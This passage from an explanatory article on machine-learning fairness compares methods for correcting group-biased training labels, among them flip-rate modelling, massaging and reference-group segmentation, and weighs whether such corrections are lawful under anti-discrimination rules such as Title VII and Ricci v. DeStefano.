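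Adriaensen and colleagues tested this situation with artificial data in which the groups truly differed and the labels were also biased. Massaging removed the real difference along with the bias, as did a method that sets a different cutoff for each group. When given the correct flip rate, their own method kept the real difference and was about as accurate as a model trained on unbiased labels.

They then tried wrong flip rates. The model was most accurate with the true rate of 30%, but small errors did little harm. A small error also does little harm at the firm, where assuming a flip rate of 20% gives B a score of 56% instead of 60%. But assuming a rate of 50% raises B's score to 90%, and B would take every place in a ranking.

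### Tests against true labels

Real datasets with both biased and unbiased labels are rare. *ABCFair* used one, a school dataset covering 856 students. It records whether each student passed an exam, along with guesses from people who had seen only the student's details. The researchers who collected the guesses had primed these people to be biased against male students.

Adriaensen and colleagues trained models on the guesses and tested them on the exam results. Their method did better than massaging and separate cutoffs on F1, a score that combines the share of passing students a model finds with the share of its predicted passes that are correct. Its predictions also came close to the real difference between boys' and girls' results. When they tested the models on the biased guesses instead, the other methods seemed better.

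The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the researchers treated the rates of bias as known. It therefore measures how much knowing those rates helps, and a company that doesn't know them shouldn't expect the same improvement. Some of the rates were still uncertain. Only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed, which left little data on how often people wrongly guessed that a failing student would pass. The model's F1 score improved when the researchers assumed that this never happened.

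The other test on real data used photographs of celebrities, labelled for whether the person's mouth was slightly open. The labelling errors were related to whether the person was smiling, whether they had high cheekbones, and whether the picture was blurry. Correcting for all three worked much better than correcting for any one of them. An employer that corrects only for sex could similarly miss errors that depend on age or parenthood.

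Parikh and colleagues made a similar comparison for image segmentation, again scoring the models against more trustworthy outlines. The table shows the gap between groups, in percentage points, in how well a model's outlines overlapped with those reference outlines. In the face data, the researchers had shrunk half of the women's outlines. In the skin data, they had used outlines from less precise annotators for half of the images of darker skin.

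| Training method | Gap for faces | Gap for skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.5 | 19.6 |
| Penalties for unfairness | 5.6 to 5.8 | 13.1 to 13.9 |
| Methods designed for random label errors | 5.8 to 6.6 | 14.6 to 14.7 |
| Outlining everyone in the reference group's style | 0.5 | 6.7 |

The penalties measured unfairness using the biased outlines, which may explain why they didn't help with the faces. On a third dataset, of cells with only slightly different outlines, the penalties did about as well as Parikh and colleagues' method (last row of the table).

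That method learns how annotators outlined each group, then outlines every new image as if it belonged to the group with better labels. At the firm, this would mean scoring everyone as if they were in A, which gives B the correct 60%. It works less well when the same features mean different things in different groups. In the maintenance technician example, scoring older workers without a diploma as if they were young would give them 40% instead of the true 70%.

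The method also needs a group whose labels are reliable. Parikh and colleagues tried automatically choosing the group whose labels were easier for the model to learn, but they warn that this group's images might just be easier, so they recommend having an expert confirm the choice. When they shrank all of the women's outlines instead of half, the method reduced the gap only from 21.0 to 8.9 points.

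### Whether correcting labels by group is lawful

Most of these corrections treat a past employee's record differently because of the person's group. Massaging, for example, removes the "good" label from 75 people in A who earned it. If the groups are defined by race or sex, anti-discrimination law might require or forbid the correction.

Kamiran and Calders argue that the law requires some correction. Anti-discrimination laws apply to an employer's future decisions, so an employer can't defend a discriminatory model by saying that it learned from past data. Deleting the column for sex isn't always enough, because laws such as Australia's Sex Discrimination Act also cover unfavourable treatment based on characteristics that people of one sex generally have. Sometimes the law requires equal treatment even when the groups differ. In 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could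 no longer charge women less than men, despite evidence that men have more accidents.

Opponents argue that correcting labels by group is itself unequal treatment. Since 1991, Title VII has barred American employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. That seems to rule out adding points to the scores of applicants from B. The provision doesn't mention the data used to build a test, so its effect on training labels is less clear.

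In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than Black and Hispanic ones. The Court held that the city needed a strong basis in evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. By the same reasoning, an employer that changes labels only because two groups' rates differ could be in a weak position. It would have a better case if a reference sample showed that managers had overlooked a quarter of group B's good employees.

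Citing Barocas and Selbst, Jiang and Nachum warn that a court could regard changed labels as falsified data. They present weights as closer to legal standards because weighting leaves every label unchanged. That may help against a charge of falsification, but it is a weaker defense against a charge of unequal treatment, since the weights also depend on group, and at the firm reweighing and massaging produce identical scores.

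Using group membership in training is different from using it to judge applicants. Kamiran and Calders want models to avoid using it to judge applicants, which they say can lead to "reverse discrimination". Their methods, like Blum and Stangl's extra weight for B's positive labels, require a developer to know the groups of past employees but not those of applicants, so the finished model can apply one rule to everybody. By contrast, setting a separate cutoff for each group requires knowing every applicant's group when the decision is made, which *ABCFair* points out is often impractical and raises privacy concerns. But only someone who has the training data can correct it, so an employer that buys a finished model has to rely on the vendor.

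An employer can avoid much of the legal problem by correcting labels without regard to group. New raters could judge everyone's work by the same rules, without knowing who did it, and their labels would replace the old ones. If the managers had underrated group B, more of its labels than group A's would change, but each change would be based only on the work.
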